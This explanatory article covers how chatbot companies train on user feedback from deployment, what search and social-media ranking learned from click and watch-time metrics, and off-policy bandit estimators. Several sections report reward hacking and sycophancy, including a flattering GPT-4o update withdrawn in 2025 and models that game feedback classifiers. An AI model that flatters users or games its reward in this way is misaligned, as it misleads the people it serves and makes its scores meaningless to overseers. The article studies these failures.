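# Training AI Chatbots on User Feedback from Deployment, and How It Fails

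## What user feedback from deployment is and how it enters training

Deployment feedback is any signal about a model's answers that comes from real users of the released product. Companies that run AI chatbots use these signals to train new versions of their models and to choose between versions. Some signals are deliberate, such as a click on the thumbs-up icon under an answer. Others are by-products of ordinary use, as when someone asks for the same answer again, copies it, or stops coming back.

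Companies trained the chatbots of the early 2020s mainly on the work of annotators, people paid to write or judge answers under written guidelines. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, the model whose training method ChatGPT inherited. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write sample answers and rank the model's outputs. Most of the questions came from customers who were already using OpenAI's models. With deployment feedback, users also judge the answers.

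One reason to train on user feedback is cost. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a smaller contract for paid comparisons costs about $500,000 and takes about six weeks to deliver, and buyers have to book work on mathematics or coding weeks ahead. Users provide clicks for free, and in large numbers. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that Tab, the autocomplete model in the code editor Cursor, handles over 400 million requests a day.

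Preference data also becomes outdated. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta built 15 successive versions of the model behind its AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta tested how well scoring models could predict which of two answers annotators would prefer. A scoring model trained on comparisons up to 18 November 2024 picked the annotators' favorite in 62% of the pairs in the 29 December batch, where guessing gives 50%. Its successor, whose training also included the December batch, reached 74%. These were paid judgments, but the way they became outdated is a good reason to want a source that provides new data every day. *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2024) argues more generally that training data should change as models improve, and reports extracting over 170,000 pieces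 of feedback from a million logged conversations.

Finally, deployment involves real people doing real tasks. Cursor's coding agent, Composer, learns mostly in simulated coding environments, but *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani et al.) reports that the computer is much easier to simulate than the user directing the agent.

### The signals

An explicit signal is feedback that a user gives on purpose, such as a rating or a choice between two answers. An implicit signal is feedback that the company infers from behavior using a rule. In RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment*, a demonstration with an open-source code editor plug-in, pressing the Tab key counts as accepting a suggestion. Making any other edit counts as rejecting it, and so does letting ten seconds pass without pressing Tab, even if the programmer is still reading the suggestion.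 Meta counts a conversation as continued if the user sends a new message within ten minutes.

| Signal | Kind | What it may mean | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up or thumbs-down | Explicit | The answer helped, or it failed | A friendly goodbye; satisfaction with an earlier answer; the topic; agreement with the user's opinion |
| Choice between two answers | Explicit | The chosen answer is better | Length or formatting; two nearly identical answers; a quick click to get on with the task |
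| Regenerating an answer | Implicit | The answer was poor | Wanting a second option, as with a poem or a picture |
| Rephrasing the question | Implicit | The model missed the point | An unclear first question; a change of mind |
| Copying the answer | Implicit | The user has a use for it | Copying it to check it elsewhere, or to show someone the mistake |
| Keeping an edit in a document or in code | Implicit | The edit works | Nobody reviewed it; the user abandoned the project |
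| Continuing the conversation | Implicit | The exchange is useful or enjoyable | An incomplete or wrong answer that forces another question |
| Returning the next day | Implicit | The product has lasting value | Habit; an employer's requirement; emotional dependence |

Several of the other possible reasons for a thumbs-up come from Meta's own data. Nie and colleagues found that users often don't give a thumbs-up when the model asks a clarifying question, but do once it gives a concrete answer. A model that predicts thumbs-ups then favors long answers over useful questions. Users also tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a chat, among thanks and good-nights, so the prediction rewarded flattery. Users who rate responses may also differ from those who never do.

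Richer signals, such as mouse and eye movements, can help predict users' preferences. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) reports that models which saw only the question and the answers predicted preferences with an accuracy of about 0.55, regardless of model size, and that mouse and eye movements carried far more weight in the prediction than answer length. Follow-up messages have produced mixed results. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) found that training models on the content of users' complaints improved performance on short test questions but not on longer, more complex ones.

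### From imitation to reward

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one) based on the text so far. Pre-training on a huge amount of web text makes the model fluent but does not make it behave like an assistant. In Lambert's example, a large Llama model from Meta completed "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with George W. Bush, then continued with Jeb Bush, John McCain and fragments of an online almanac.

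Post-training turns such a model into an assistant. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates sample answers. For a prompt *x* and a sample answer *y* of *T* tokens, training lowers the loss

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where θ stands for the model's weights, *y<sub>t</sub>* for the token at position *t*, and *y<sub><t</sub>* for the tokens before it. The symbol π<sub>θ</sub> is the policy, meaning the model seen as a rule that gives each possible answer a probability. The loss falls as the sample answer becomes more probable.

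Imitation cannot express that one answer is better than another. For that, developers train a reward model, which reads a prompt and an answer and returns a score, *r*<sub>φ</sub>(*x*, *y*), with weights φ of its own. The usual version rests on a formula for paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r_\phi(x, y_c) - r_\phi(x, y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

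The left side is the probability that a judge prefers the chosen answer *y<sub>c</sub>* to the rejected answer *y<sub>r</sub>*. The function σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three points gives 95%. Training minimizes the negative logarithm of this probability, averaged over all recorded comparisons, so the loss is largest when the rejected answer scores far above the chosen one.

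Only the difference between two scores matters here, so scores for different prompts may not be comparable. Meta had this problem when it picked prompts with low average scores to find difficult ones. Long conversations scored low for reasons unrelated to difficulty, and the selection contained four times too many role-play and romantic chats.

The last stage is reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less so. The objective is expected reward minus β times KL divergence:

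$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim \pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\big]$$

- *D* is the collection of prompts, and 𝔼 denotes an average, in the first term over prompts from *D* and answers that the current policy writes to them.
- π<sub>ref</sub> is the reference model, usually the model as it stood after supervised fine-tuning.
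- *D*<sub>KL</sub> is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of log π<sub>θ</sub>(*y* | *x*) − log π<sub>ref</sub>(*y* | *x*) over the current policy's answers. It is zero when the two models behave identically, and it grows quickly when the new model favors answers that the old one found improbable.
- β is a positive number that sets the price of moving away from the reference. The whole second term is the KL penalty.

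The objective has an exact solution, in which the best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to π<sub>ref</sub>(*y* | *x*) · exp(*r*<sub>φ</sub>(*x*, *y*)/β). A small bias in the reward can therefore have a large effect on the policy when β is small. If a flattering answer scores half a point more than an equally useful plain one, full optimization multiplies the odds of the flattering answer over the plain one by about 1.6 when β = 1 and by about 148 when β = 0.1.

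The average in the first term is over answers from the model being trained. Such data are called on-policy, while data from an earlier or different model are off-policy. Users' clicks become off-policy as soon as training changes the model, because users were responding to the previous version's answers. A reward model can score answers that no user has seen, but it has to extrapolate to do so. The alternative is to release the updated model and collect new clicks, which took Cursor 1.5 to 2 hours per round for Tab.

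People also use the terms loosely, for data from a close relative of the current model. Meta trained one starting model twice, once on prompts from the latest version's traffic and once on prompts from older versions, and compared the two resulting models on live users. The model trained on recent prompts had 10.6% more engagement depth (how much people used the characters, among those who used them at all) and 1.6% more breadth (how regularly people used them).

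### One thumbs-up, from click to release

When a user asks ChatGPT to draft a resignation letter and clicks thumbs-up on the result, the click is useful for training only together with the conversation and the answer it rates. According to OpenAI's help page *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the company may train on the entire conversation attached to such a rating, even if the user has opted out of training. OpenAI first takes steps to reduce personal information, and it excludes business customers' data by default.

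OpenAI has not published its filtering in detail, but Meta has. Meta's pipeline discards many user clicks. It removes conversations that fail privacy and safety checks, then groups prompts by meaning and drops near-duplicates. It then applies quotas, which require at least 10% of the samples to be opening turns and limit any single AI character to 3% of the conversations.

The Bradley-Terry formula requires a comparison between two answers, but a thumbs-up rates only one. Meta therefore trained classifiers to estimate the probability of a thumbs-up from the conversation and the answer. Nie and colleagues found that a classifier could do well by recognizing the kind of chat instead of judging the answer, because some kinds of chat attract more thumbs-ups than others. Paired comparisons largely avoid this problem because both answers in a pair respond to the same conversation.

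During reinforcement learning, the estimate can be one of several rewards. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes combining signals for correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer. The relative weights of these signals shape the model's behavior, and raising one weight reduces the influence of the other signals.

The result is a checkpoint, a saved version of the model's weights, which then has to pass tests. OpenAI runs it on collections of test questions, has experienced staff talk to it, and checks its safety. If it still looks promising, the company runs an A/B test, giving the new model to a random group of users and comparing their average behavior with that of users on the old one. Meta's tests ran for seven days, typically with 10% of traffic in each group. After release, users click on the new model's answers, and the feedback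 loop, in which a deployed model changes its successor's training data, starts again. The click on the resignation letter, along with many others, may have very slightly changed how the model answers other users on unrelated subjects.

### Four uses of the same data

Companies use the feedback at different stages of this process. When it is used as a reward, reinforcement learning trains the model to increase that reward, a number, over many rounds. OpenAI added thumbs data to its rewards in the spring of 2025. Meta decided against using feedback as a reward because its classifiers were too easy to exploit.

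Meta used predicted thumbs-ups and predicted continuation of the conversation to help filter its fine-tuning data. For each real prompt, a model wrote several candidate answers, a reward model ranked them, and the best one entered the data if its score cleared a threshold. The two predictions served as additional scores in that ranking. Meta had also tried "love" reactions, thumbs-downs and written comments, but dropped them. Because this method can only pick from answers that an existing model already produces, it changes a model less than reinforcement learning does. Lambert notes that the difference is large when measured by KL divergence from the starting model.

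Companies can also use feedback to choose between finished versions of a chatbot. OpenAI compares thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side choices and usage patterns in its A/B tests. These tests don't change the model's weights, but a company that repeatedly releases the version with the best metrics is still optimizing for those metrics.

The last use of feedback is to find failures. Meta saw in live traffic that its model often replied in English to people who wrote in Hindi. Engineers built training data to correct this and cut the failure rate on a difficult test set from 75% to 1.5%. They used the feedback to find the problem, then decided for themselves what a good answer would be.

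Goodhart's law is the general reason for caution about the uses of feedback that involve optimization. It is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who made the point about British monetary policy in 1975, and is usually worded as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". In ordinary use, good answers tend to get thumbs-ups because helping people is the most common way to earn one. Optimization favors whatever scores highest, including answers that score well through length, confidence or flattery, and stronger optimization produces more of them. Quality typically rises for a while and then falls as the score keeps climbing. The result is reward hacking, in which a model scores high on the training signal without the quality that the signal was meant to measure. A KL penalty slows this process but doesn't correct the errors in the reward. For example, the reward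 model for the twelfth version of Meta's model rated it higher than the previous version on 70.7% of prompts from user traffic, yet engagement depth fell by 2.9% in the live test. An A/B test could reveal that problem because the score no longer matched what users did. It is much less help when users' clicks don't match their interests, as with the flattering GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025, days after releasing it on the strength of good test results.

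## Clicks and watch time: what search and recommendation learned from 2000 onwards

Search engines, video sites and social networks trained on their users' behavior long before chatbots did, and several had to change which behavior they optimized for. Clicks were the obvious place to start, though it was less clear what a click meant. By 2002 Thorsten Joachims, a computer scientist at Cornell University, had published a method for training a search engine on clicks.

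### Position bias

People click on the top search result partly because it is at the top. Researchers call this position bias, meaning that an item's place in a list affects how many clicks it gets, whatever its quality. Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2007) studied it in *Evaluating the Accuracy of Implicit Feedback from Clicks and Query Reformulations* by tracking students' eyes while they searched.

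In the first of two studies, 34 Cornell undergraduates used Google to answer ten questions, such as where to find the route map for Greyhound buses. In the second, 22 students answered the same questions, but a program between the browser and Google altered some results pages. One group saw Google's normal order, another saw the top two results swapped, and a third saw the whole list in reverse. None of the students suspected that results had been altered. Separate judges ranked the results by how promising their titles and excerpts looked.

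Students looked at the first and second results about equally often but clicked on the first far more. The swapped group helps show whether this was only because Google's first result was usually better. On 36 of that group's results pages, the judges preferred the second result. Students clicked only the first result on 10 of those pages and only the second on 7. When the judges preferred the first result, students clicked only the first on 15 pages and only the second on 1. These numbers are small, but the group with normal results showed the same pattern. Joachims and colleagues suspect that the students trusted Google's ranking. Students also had to scroll to see results below about sixth place, and often didn't.

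Clicks also depended on the quality of the other results. Students who saw the reversed list clicked on results that the judges ranked lower, with an average rank of 2.45 instead of 2.10, where 1 is the best on the page. A click therefore means roughly that the user thought the result was the best of those they looked at, and it may still be bad.

The solution was to treat clicks as comparisons. If someone skips the second result and clicks on the third, the third counts as better than the second. A click on the top result gives no comparison. In the first study, preferences extracted this way matched the judges' in 80.8% of cases, while two judges agreed with each other in 89.5%. The rule works because each comparison requires the user to go against the ranking, so position bias cannot create one. Later methods use more of the data by giving extra weight to clicks on results that users rarely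 see.

Another rule compared the clicked result with the unclicked one just below it. It looked even better, with 84.1% agreement in the first study. But a user who blindly clicked the first result every time would have produced 62.4% agreement, because Google's order was already mostly right. Feedback can look accurate just because it confirms what the current system does.

### More searches from worse results

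Comparing clicks helps to rank results, but a company also needs to know whether the product as a whole is improving. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes an experiment at Microsoft's search engine Bing in which a bug gave some users very poor results. The number of distinct queries per user rose by over 10% because people searched again when their first search failed. Revenue per user rose by over 30% because they clicked on more ads, which looked more relevant next to bad results. Microsoft's executives had made Bing's share of all searches and its revenue per search two of their top long-term goals, so the bug looked like a success by those measures.

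To find a better metric, Kohavi and colleagues split the number of queries into three factors:

$$\frac{\text{distinct queries}}{\text{month}} = \frac{\text{users}}{\text{month}} \times \frac{\text{sessions}}{\text{user}} \times \frac{\text{distinct queries}}{\text{session}}$$

Bing made sessions per user a key part of how it judged experiments. A session starts with a query and ends after 30 minutes without activity, and sessions per user should rise if satisfied people come back more often. The number of users can't show which version is better in an A/B test, because the company decides how many people get each one. Queries per session are ambiguous, because people may search more when they are struggling and less when they have given up.

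Suppose someone uses Bing ten times a month and types two queries each time, for a total of 20. If a new version with worse results raises that to 2.2 queries per visit, the total rises to 22 and the new version appears better. If the person later cuts back to eight visits a month, the total falls to 17.6, but a short test may measure only the increase.

Sessions per user has a practical drawback, which is that small changes in it are hard to detect. The margin of error for a percentage change is roughly proportional to

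$$\frac{CV}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where *n* is the number of users and *CV*, the coefficient of variation, is the standard deviation divided by the mean. For most metrics *CV* stays constant, so a longer test brings in more users and gives a more precise answer. For sessions per user, *CV* grew over a month almost as fast as √*n*, so the extra weeks added almost no precision. The remedy is to include more users per day.

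A bad version can also affect users after the test ends. Another bug gave users what Kohavi and colleagues call a really bad experience, and the affected groups had not fully recovered three months later.

### YouTube: clicks, minutes, stars

In 2011, YouTube's engineers used machine learning to recommend the videos that would get the most clicks, and views shot up. In Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy*, Cristos Goodrow, who ran search and recommendations, described how someone looking for footage of a fight would click on a picture of a punch and get a man in his living room talking about the fight. The viewer would try another video, then another, and the system counted each click as a success.

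On 15 March 2012 YouTube switched to optimizing its recommendations for watch time. Views fell by about 20% in a day, while the number of visitors held steady and watch time rose. One video maker phoned Goodrow to say he could no longer pay his mortgage. Watch time was also good for business, since longer viewing left more room for ads.

Video makers adapted to the new metric, as they had adapted to the old one. In its 2012 post *Why We Focus on Watch Time*, YouTube reported that some were shortening their videos so that more viewers would reach the end, while others were lengthening them to gain more watch time. It warned both groups that this could backfire, because the system favored videos that led to longer viewing sessions overall.

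Watch time was a flawed measure too. In a 2021 account of its recommendation system, YouTube gives the example of staying up late watching random videos instead of learning a language. It therefore began asking viewers to rate videos from one to five stars, and counted only time spent on videos rated four or five stars as "valued watchtime". Most people never fill in a survey, so YouTube trained a model to predict their answers, and it checks the predictions against real answers held out of the training data. This model is very close to a reward model for chatbots. YouTube also kept using the older signals, and Search Engine Journal reported in 2025 that click-through rates and watch time still mattered.

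YouTube also decided to overrule viewer satisfaction in some cases. Some viewers may be very satisfied with a video that says the Earth is flat, but the company doesn't want to recommend it. For news and information, human evaluators rate videos and channels under published guidelines, and YouTube trains a model to apply their judgments across the site. Limiting the influence of user feedback didn't always reduce engagement. When YouTube demoted tabloid-style videos, watch time rose by 0.5% over two and a half months.

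### Facebook's points for anger

Facebook moved in the opposite direction, from passive viewing to active responses. In January 2018 Adam Mosseri, then head of its News Feed, announced in *Bringing People Closer Together* (Mosseri, 2018) that the feed would favor posts that started conversations, especially among friends and family. He warned publishers that people might spend less time watching their videos. Chief executive Mark Zuckerberg presented the change as a sacrifice for users' well-being. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a Wall Street Journal investigation, describes internal documents that show another motive. Comments, likes and reshares had been declining through 2017, and the company feared that people would eventually stop using Facebook.

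Facebook called its new metric "meaningful social interactions". It gave a post one point for a like, five for an emoji reaction or a reshare without text, and 30 for a significant comment, with multipliers for how well the people knew each other. Before multipliers, a post with 10 likes and 10 significant but furious comments earned 310 points, compared with 100 for a post that got only 100 likes.

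The change had some of the effects Facebook wanted. Comments fell more slowly, and in most tests more people used Facebook each day. But when Facebook surveyed users in the summer of 2018, many felt that their feeds had become worse. Publishers and politicians noticed which posts did well. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the new ranking had led it to increase the share of its posts that were negative from 50% to 80%. Facebook's staff proposed removing a boost for posts that were likely to spread through long chains of reshares. Facebook removed it for civic and health topics in 2020, but Zuckerberg didn't want to go further if doing so reduced engagement.

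*Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021), a Washington Post article, describes how Facebook began in 2017 to count every emoji reaction, including the angry face, as five likes. Facebook reasoned that a reaction took more effort than a like and so showed stronger feeling. Zuckerberg encouraged users to click the angry face on posts they disliked, although this led the system to show them more such posts. In 2019 the company's data scientists confirmed that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation and low-quality news.

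Facebook cut the weight of each reaction to four times that of a like in 2018, and to one and a half times in 2020. In September 2020 it cut the weight of the angry face to zero and raised "love" and "sad" to twice that of a like. Users then saw less misinformation and graphic violence, and their activity on Facebook stayed the same.

### What Twitter users said they wanted

Outsiders can't easily tell whether a ranking promotes divisive posts or just gives people what they like, because someone with an angry feed may have chosen to follow angry people. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) separated these explanations by auditing Twitter (now X), which ranked tweets by the predicted chance of replies, retweets and other engagement.

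In February 2023, 806 American users installed a browser extension that recorded the first ten tweets in their personalized feed. For comparison, the researchers collected the ten newest tweets from the accounts each person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order, without being told which feed they came from. They judged each tweet's emotions and politics, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

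Tweets in the personalized feed expressed more anger than those in the chronological feed, by 0.47 standard deviations (a standard deviation here is the typical spread of ratings in the chronological feed). Among political tweets, the difference was 0.75. The personalized feed also had more partisan tweets and more hostility toward the other political side, each by 0.24, and it left participants feeling worse about that side. Yet participants preferred its tweets only slightly overall, by 0.06, and liked its political tweets less, by 0.18. Twitter's own experiments had shown that people spent more time on the site with the personalized feed. Some researchers explain such gaps between what people spend time on and what they say they prefer as a conflict between impulsive and considered choices.

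*Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems* (Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi, 2023) also found that Twitter's ranking favored emotional and toxic tweets. It is less certain whether this has lasting effects on people. Milli and colleagues point to an experiment on Facebook and Instagram that found the ranking did not significantly affect political polarization. Their own study measured feelings right after each tweet, and its participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general.

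Milli and colleagues also tried a feed made up of the ten tweets each participant most wanted to see, out of the roughly 20 they had rated. This feed was less angry and less partisan, but mostly because it had fewer tweets from the other political side. Hostility toward the participant's own side fell, while hostility toward the other side stayed about the same. Even when people think about what they want, they may still choose to hear that they are right. Asking users what they want may therefore not prevent sycophancy in chatbots, meaning agreement or flattery at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests.

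A newer paper, *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (2026), suggests how the mismatch arises. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues surveyed 715 American users about their values and used a language model to label the values expressed in posts. People tended to follow accounts that shared their values (a correlation of 0.30), but X's ranking tended to promote posts that didn't (−0.15), although a repeat of the study found a slight match for Republicans. Likes and reposts fitted people's values well, but replies didn't, probably because people often reply to disagree. X may give a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Arguing with a post could then bring more posts like it, in a feedback loop, though Epstein and colleagues have not tested whether this causes the mismatch.

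### Selecting and composing

Some of these lessons apply directly to chatbots. Meta's signal for a continued conversation is as ambiguous as Bing's queries per session. Return visits are a better sign of satisfaction, but only if dissatisfied people leave. That is plausible for a search engine with a competitor one click away, but less plausible for a companion chatbot that a lonely person has come to depend on.

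Position bias matters less for chatbots than for search, because a chatbot usually shows one answer, and the company can randomize the order when it shows answers side by side. But search clicks were usable because the clicked result could be compared with the ones the user skipped, and a single answer has no skipped alternative. Rephrased questions may provide some of the missing comparisons. Joachims and colleagues found that when students clicked on nothing and searched again, the result they eventually chose was better than the top two from the failed search in about 84% of comparisons.

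Chatbots also have no equivalent of the misleading thumbnail, because users can read an answer before they rate it. Users still rate most advice before trying it.

The biggest difference is that a recommender selects from existing items, while a chatbot composes an answer for each user. Facebook could promote angry posts only if somebody wrote them, and the Polish party had to change its own habits to benefit. Training a chatbot on the same kind of signal changes the answers themselves. A chatbot can also praise one user's business plan and agree with another's politics, whereas a video is the same for everyone who watches it.

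YouTube's safeguard of having evaluators judge videos is harder to copy for a chatbot. Evaluators can judge a video once, before millions of people see it, but a chatbot's answer is new and may have only one reader. The company therefore has to build the evaluators' standards into the model or check answers automatically as the model writes them. A popular video also collects ratings from many viewers, while an answer in an ordinary private chat gets one at most, so a reward model has to extrapolate from far fewer ratings per answer.

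Because a chatbot composes its answers, however, it can write a fair account of an opposing view itself, while a recommender can only show what other people have written. Milli and colleagues could only rearrange about 20 tweets per person, half of which Twitter had picked for engagement. They suggest that users might welcome civil posts from the other side if there were more of them.

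## Learning from logged interactions: the bandit methods of the 2010s and their limits for chatbots

A user's thumbs-up on a chatbot's answer doesn't show how that user would have rated a different answer. Researchers call such data bandit feedback, after the slot machines called one-armed bandits, because a gambler sees only the payout from the machine they played. During the 2010s, researchers working on ads, news pages and search engines developed ways to estimate from old logs how a new system would have performed. A company could then compare many candidate systems without showing any of them to users, whereas an A/B test has to show each one to some users.

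*Counterfactual Risk Minimization* (Swaminathan and Joachims, 2015) explains that logs are hard to learn from because they are biased and incomplete. Answers the old system favored make up most of the log, and reactions to answers it didn't give are missing.

### Reweighting the log

For a chatbot, the context *x* is the user's message and the conversation so far, the action *y* is the answer, and the reward *r* is the user's reaction as a number, such as 1 for a thumbs-up and 0 otherwise. The logging policy π<sub>0</sub> is the model that wrote the answers in the log, and the new policy π is the model that the company is considering. The company wants to know the new policy's value, which is the average reward it would earn:

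$$V(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\sum_{y} \pi(y \mid x)\, r(x,y)\Big]$$

Here *r*(*x*, *y*) is the average reward for answer *y* in context *x*. A plain average of the log gives the wrong result because its answers came from π<sub>0</sub>. But multiplying and dividing each term by π<sub>0</sub>(*y* | *x*) leaves the sum unchanged, and turns it into an average over the logging policy's answers:

$$V(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\sum_{y} \pi_0(y \mid x)\, \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}\, r(x,y)\Big] \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, r_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{\pi(y_i \mid x_i)}{\pi_0(y_i \mid x_i)}$$

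The expression on the right of the ≈ sign is the inverse propensity estimator, where *n* is the number of logged answers. The propensity is the probability that the logging policy would give the answer it gave, and the weight *w<sub>i</sub>* is above 1 if the new policy would give that answer more often. The estimator is unbiased (right on average over many possible logs) if the logging policy could have given every answer that the new policy might give. If π<sub>0</sub> is zero for some of those answers, the log contains no evidence about them.

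Suppose a chatbot picks at random between two styles. It uses style A 80% of the time, and users like 60% of those answers. It uses style B 20% of the time, and users like 70% of those. Out of 100 answers, users like 48 in style A and 14 in style B, or 62% overall. To estimate how a policy with the shares reversed would do, the company weights each A answer by 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 and each B answer by 0.8/0.2 = 4. The estimate is (48 × 0.25 + 14 × 4)/100 = 68%, the share of answers users would like under the reversed policy.

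This works because the chatbot picked styles at random. If it used style B mostly for programmers, and programmers liked most answers regardless of style, the company would need separate probabilities for programmers and for everyone else.

### When a few answers decide the estimate

In this example, one more like for a B answer adds four points to the estimate, while one more for an A answer adds a quarter of a point. The estimate therefore varies a lot from log to log. Suppose that by chance 30 of the 100 answers are in style B, and users like each style at the same rate as before. The true value of the reversed policy is still 68%, but the available methods disagree:

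| Method | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Plain average of the log | 63.0% |
| Inverse propensity | 94.5% |
| Inverse propensity with weights clipped at 2 | 52.5% |
| Self-normalized | 68.7% |
| Doubly robust, with a reward model that predicts 65% for both styles | 70.1% |
| Best constant baseline (about 0.71) | 68.0% |

Clipping caps every weight at some maximum, which limits the influence of any single answer but biases the estimate. With a cap of 2, the estimate would be 40% instead of 68%, even if the log contained exactly 20 B answers.

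Self-normalization divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of answers. The weights should average 1, and in the unlucky log they average 1.375, so the division removes most of the error. The estimate has a small bias that disappears as the log grows, and always lies between the lowest and highest rewards in the log.

Staying in that range matters most when an algorithm searches for the policy with the highest estimate. *The Self-Normalized Estimator for Counterfactual Learning* (Swaminathan and Joachims, 2015) shows that the search can raise the estimate through the weights alone, regardless of the rewards. In the paper's example, a system picks one of *k* possible answers at random. The right answer earns a reward of 2 and any other answer earns 1, so no policy can average more than 2. But if each question appears only once in the log, a policy that repeats the logged answers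 gets an estimate of at least *k*, or 1,000 with 1,000 possible answers. Negative rewards cause the opposite problem. If a company recorded a thumbs-down as −1 and everything else as 0, a model that avoided every answer in the log would get the highest possible estimate, 0.

Doubly robust estimation adds a model that predicts rewards, much like a chatbot's reward model. Dudík, Langford and Li (2011) applied this older statistical technique to logged decisions in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning*. The estimate starts from the predictions for the new policy's answers and uses the log to correct them:

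$$\hat V_{\mathrm{DR}}(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\hat r(x_i,\pi) + w_i\big(r_i - \hat r(x_i,y_i)\big)\Big]$$

Here *r̂*(*x<sub>i</sub>*, *y<sub>i</sub>*) is the predicted reward for the logged answer, and *r̂*(*x<sub>i</sub>*, π) is the average predicted reward for the answers that the new policy would give. Large weights now multiply only the prediction errors. The bias is the average product of the error in the predictions and the relative error in the propensities, so the estimate is unbiased if either the predictions or the propensities are correct. If the predictions are 10 points too high and the propensities are 10% off, the estimate is off by about one point.

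Using a constant instead of the predictions still improves the estimate. In *Additive Control Variates Dominate Self-Normalisation in Off-Policy Evaluation*, Jeunen and Gupta (2026) proved that, with enough data, using the best constant is at least as accurate as self-normalization and usually more accurate. For the unlucky log, this method gives exactly 68% because only the number of B answers was unusual. Jeunen and Gupta still consider self-normalization a convenient default for very small samples.

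Counterfactual risk minimization uses these estimates to train a new policy. Some candidates will have high estimates only because their weights vary wildly, and a search for the highest estimate tends to find them. Swaminathan and Joachims therefore subtract a penalty for uncertainty:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \hat V_{M}(\pi) - \lambda\sqrt{\frac{\widehat{\mathrm{Var}}(\pi)}{n}}$$

The first term is the estimate with weights clipped at *M*, Var is the variance of the weighted rewards, and λ sets the size of the penalty. The penalty favors policies close to the logging policy, much as a KL penalty does. On a dataset with 22 possible labels per item and feedback simulated from the correct labels, the logging policy got 3.4 labels wrong on average. Training on the weighted log cut this to 2.8, and adding the penalty cut it to 2.2. A model trained on all the correct labels got 1.2 wrong. When Swaminathan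 and Joachims made a logging policy almost deterministic, training could only match that policy's top choices.

### Why long answers break the weights

The example had only two styles, but the number of possible 200-token answers is enormous. An answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its weight is the product of 200 ratios, one for each token. If the new model makes each token 5% more probable, the weight is 1.05<sup>200</sup>, or about 17,000, and if it makes each token 5% less probable, the weight is about 0.000035.

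Since the weights average 1 in the long run, a few enormous weights mean that nearly all the others are close to zero. Many logs contain none of the enormous weights, so their estimates are far too low. When a log does contain one, a single user's click can determine the estimate. Doubly robust estimation doesn't solve this problem, because weights near zero remove its correction and leave little more than the model's predictions, as *OTROPE* (Xiang, Zhang and Cai, 2026) shows.

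Chatbots usually sample their tokens at random, which gives the log some variety. But many systems never sample very improbable tokens, so any answer containing one has a logging probability of zero.

Reinforcement learning has the same problem when it trains on answers from a slightly older version of the model. Group Sequence Policy Optimization (2025) weights each answer by the geometric mean of its token ratios, so an answer whose tokens all have a ratio of 1.05 gets a weight of 1.05. *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that these weights are steadier but no longer correct exactly for the difference between the models. *VESPO* (2026) adds that long and short answers with the same average ratio get the same weight. If every token has a ratio of 1.05, the true weight is about 1.6 for a 10-token answer and about 17,000 for a 200-token answer.

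### Star ratings and searches at eBay

Even perfect weights can't fix feedback that has little to do with quality. *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?* (Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues, 2018) tested bandit methods on user ratings of 69,412 eBay product titles. eBay had machine-translated the titles from English into Spanish and let users rate the translations from one to five stars.

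Half of these titles had five stars. When three bilingual annotators rated 1,000 of the translations, their average ratings did not correlate with the users' ratings (−0.05), though the annotators also agreed little with one another. The annotators gave one title, for bean plants, an average of 4.66, but users gave it one star. Kreutzer and colleagues suggest that users may have been rating the product, the picture or the purchase rather than the translation.

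The starting model scored 28.4 on BLEU, which rates translations from 0 to 100 by their overlap with reference translations. Training on the star ratings gave 28.2, and so did training on randomized ratings. In an early case of reward hacking in a text generator, a method based on doubly robust estimation raised the predicted user reward from 53.9 to 55.4 without improving BLEU, because the reward model overrated translations with serious mistakes.

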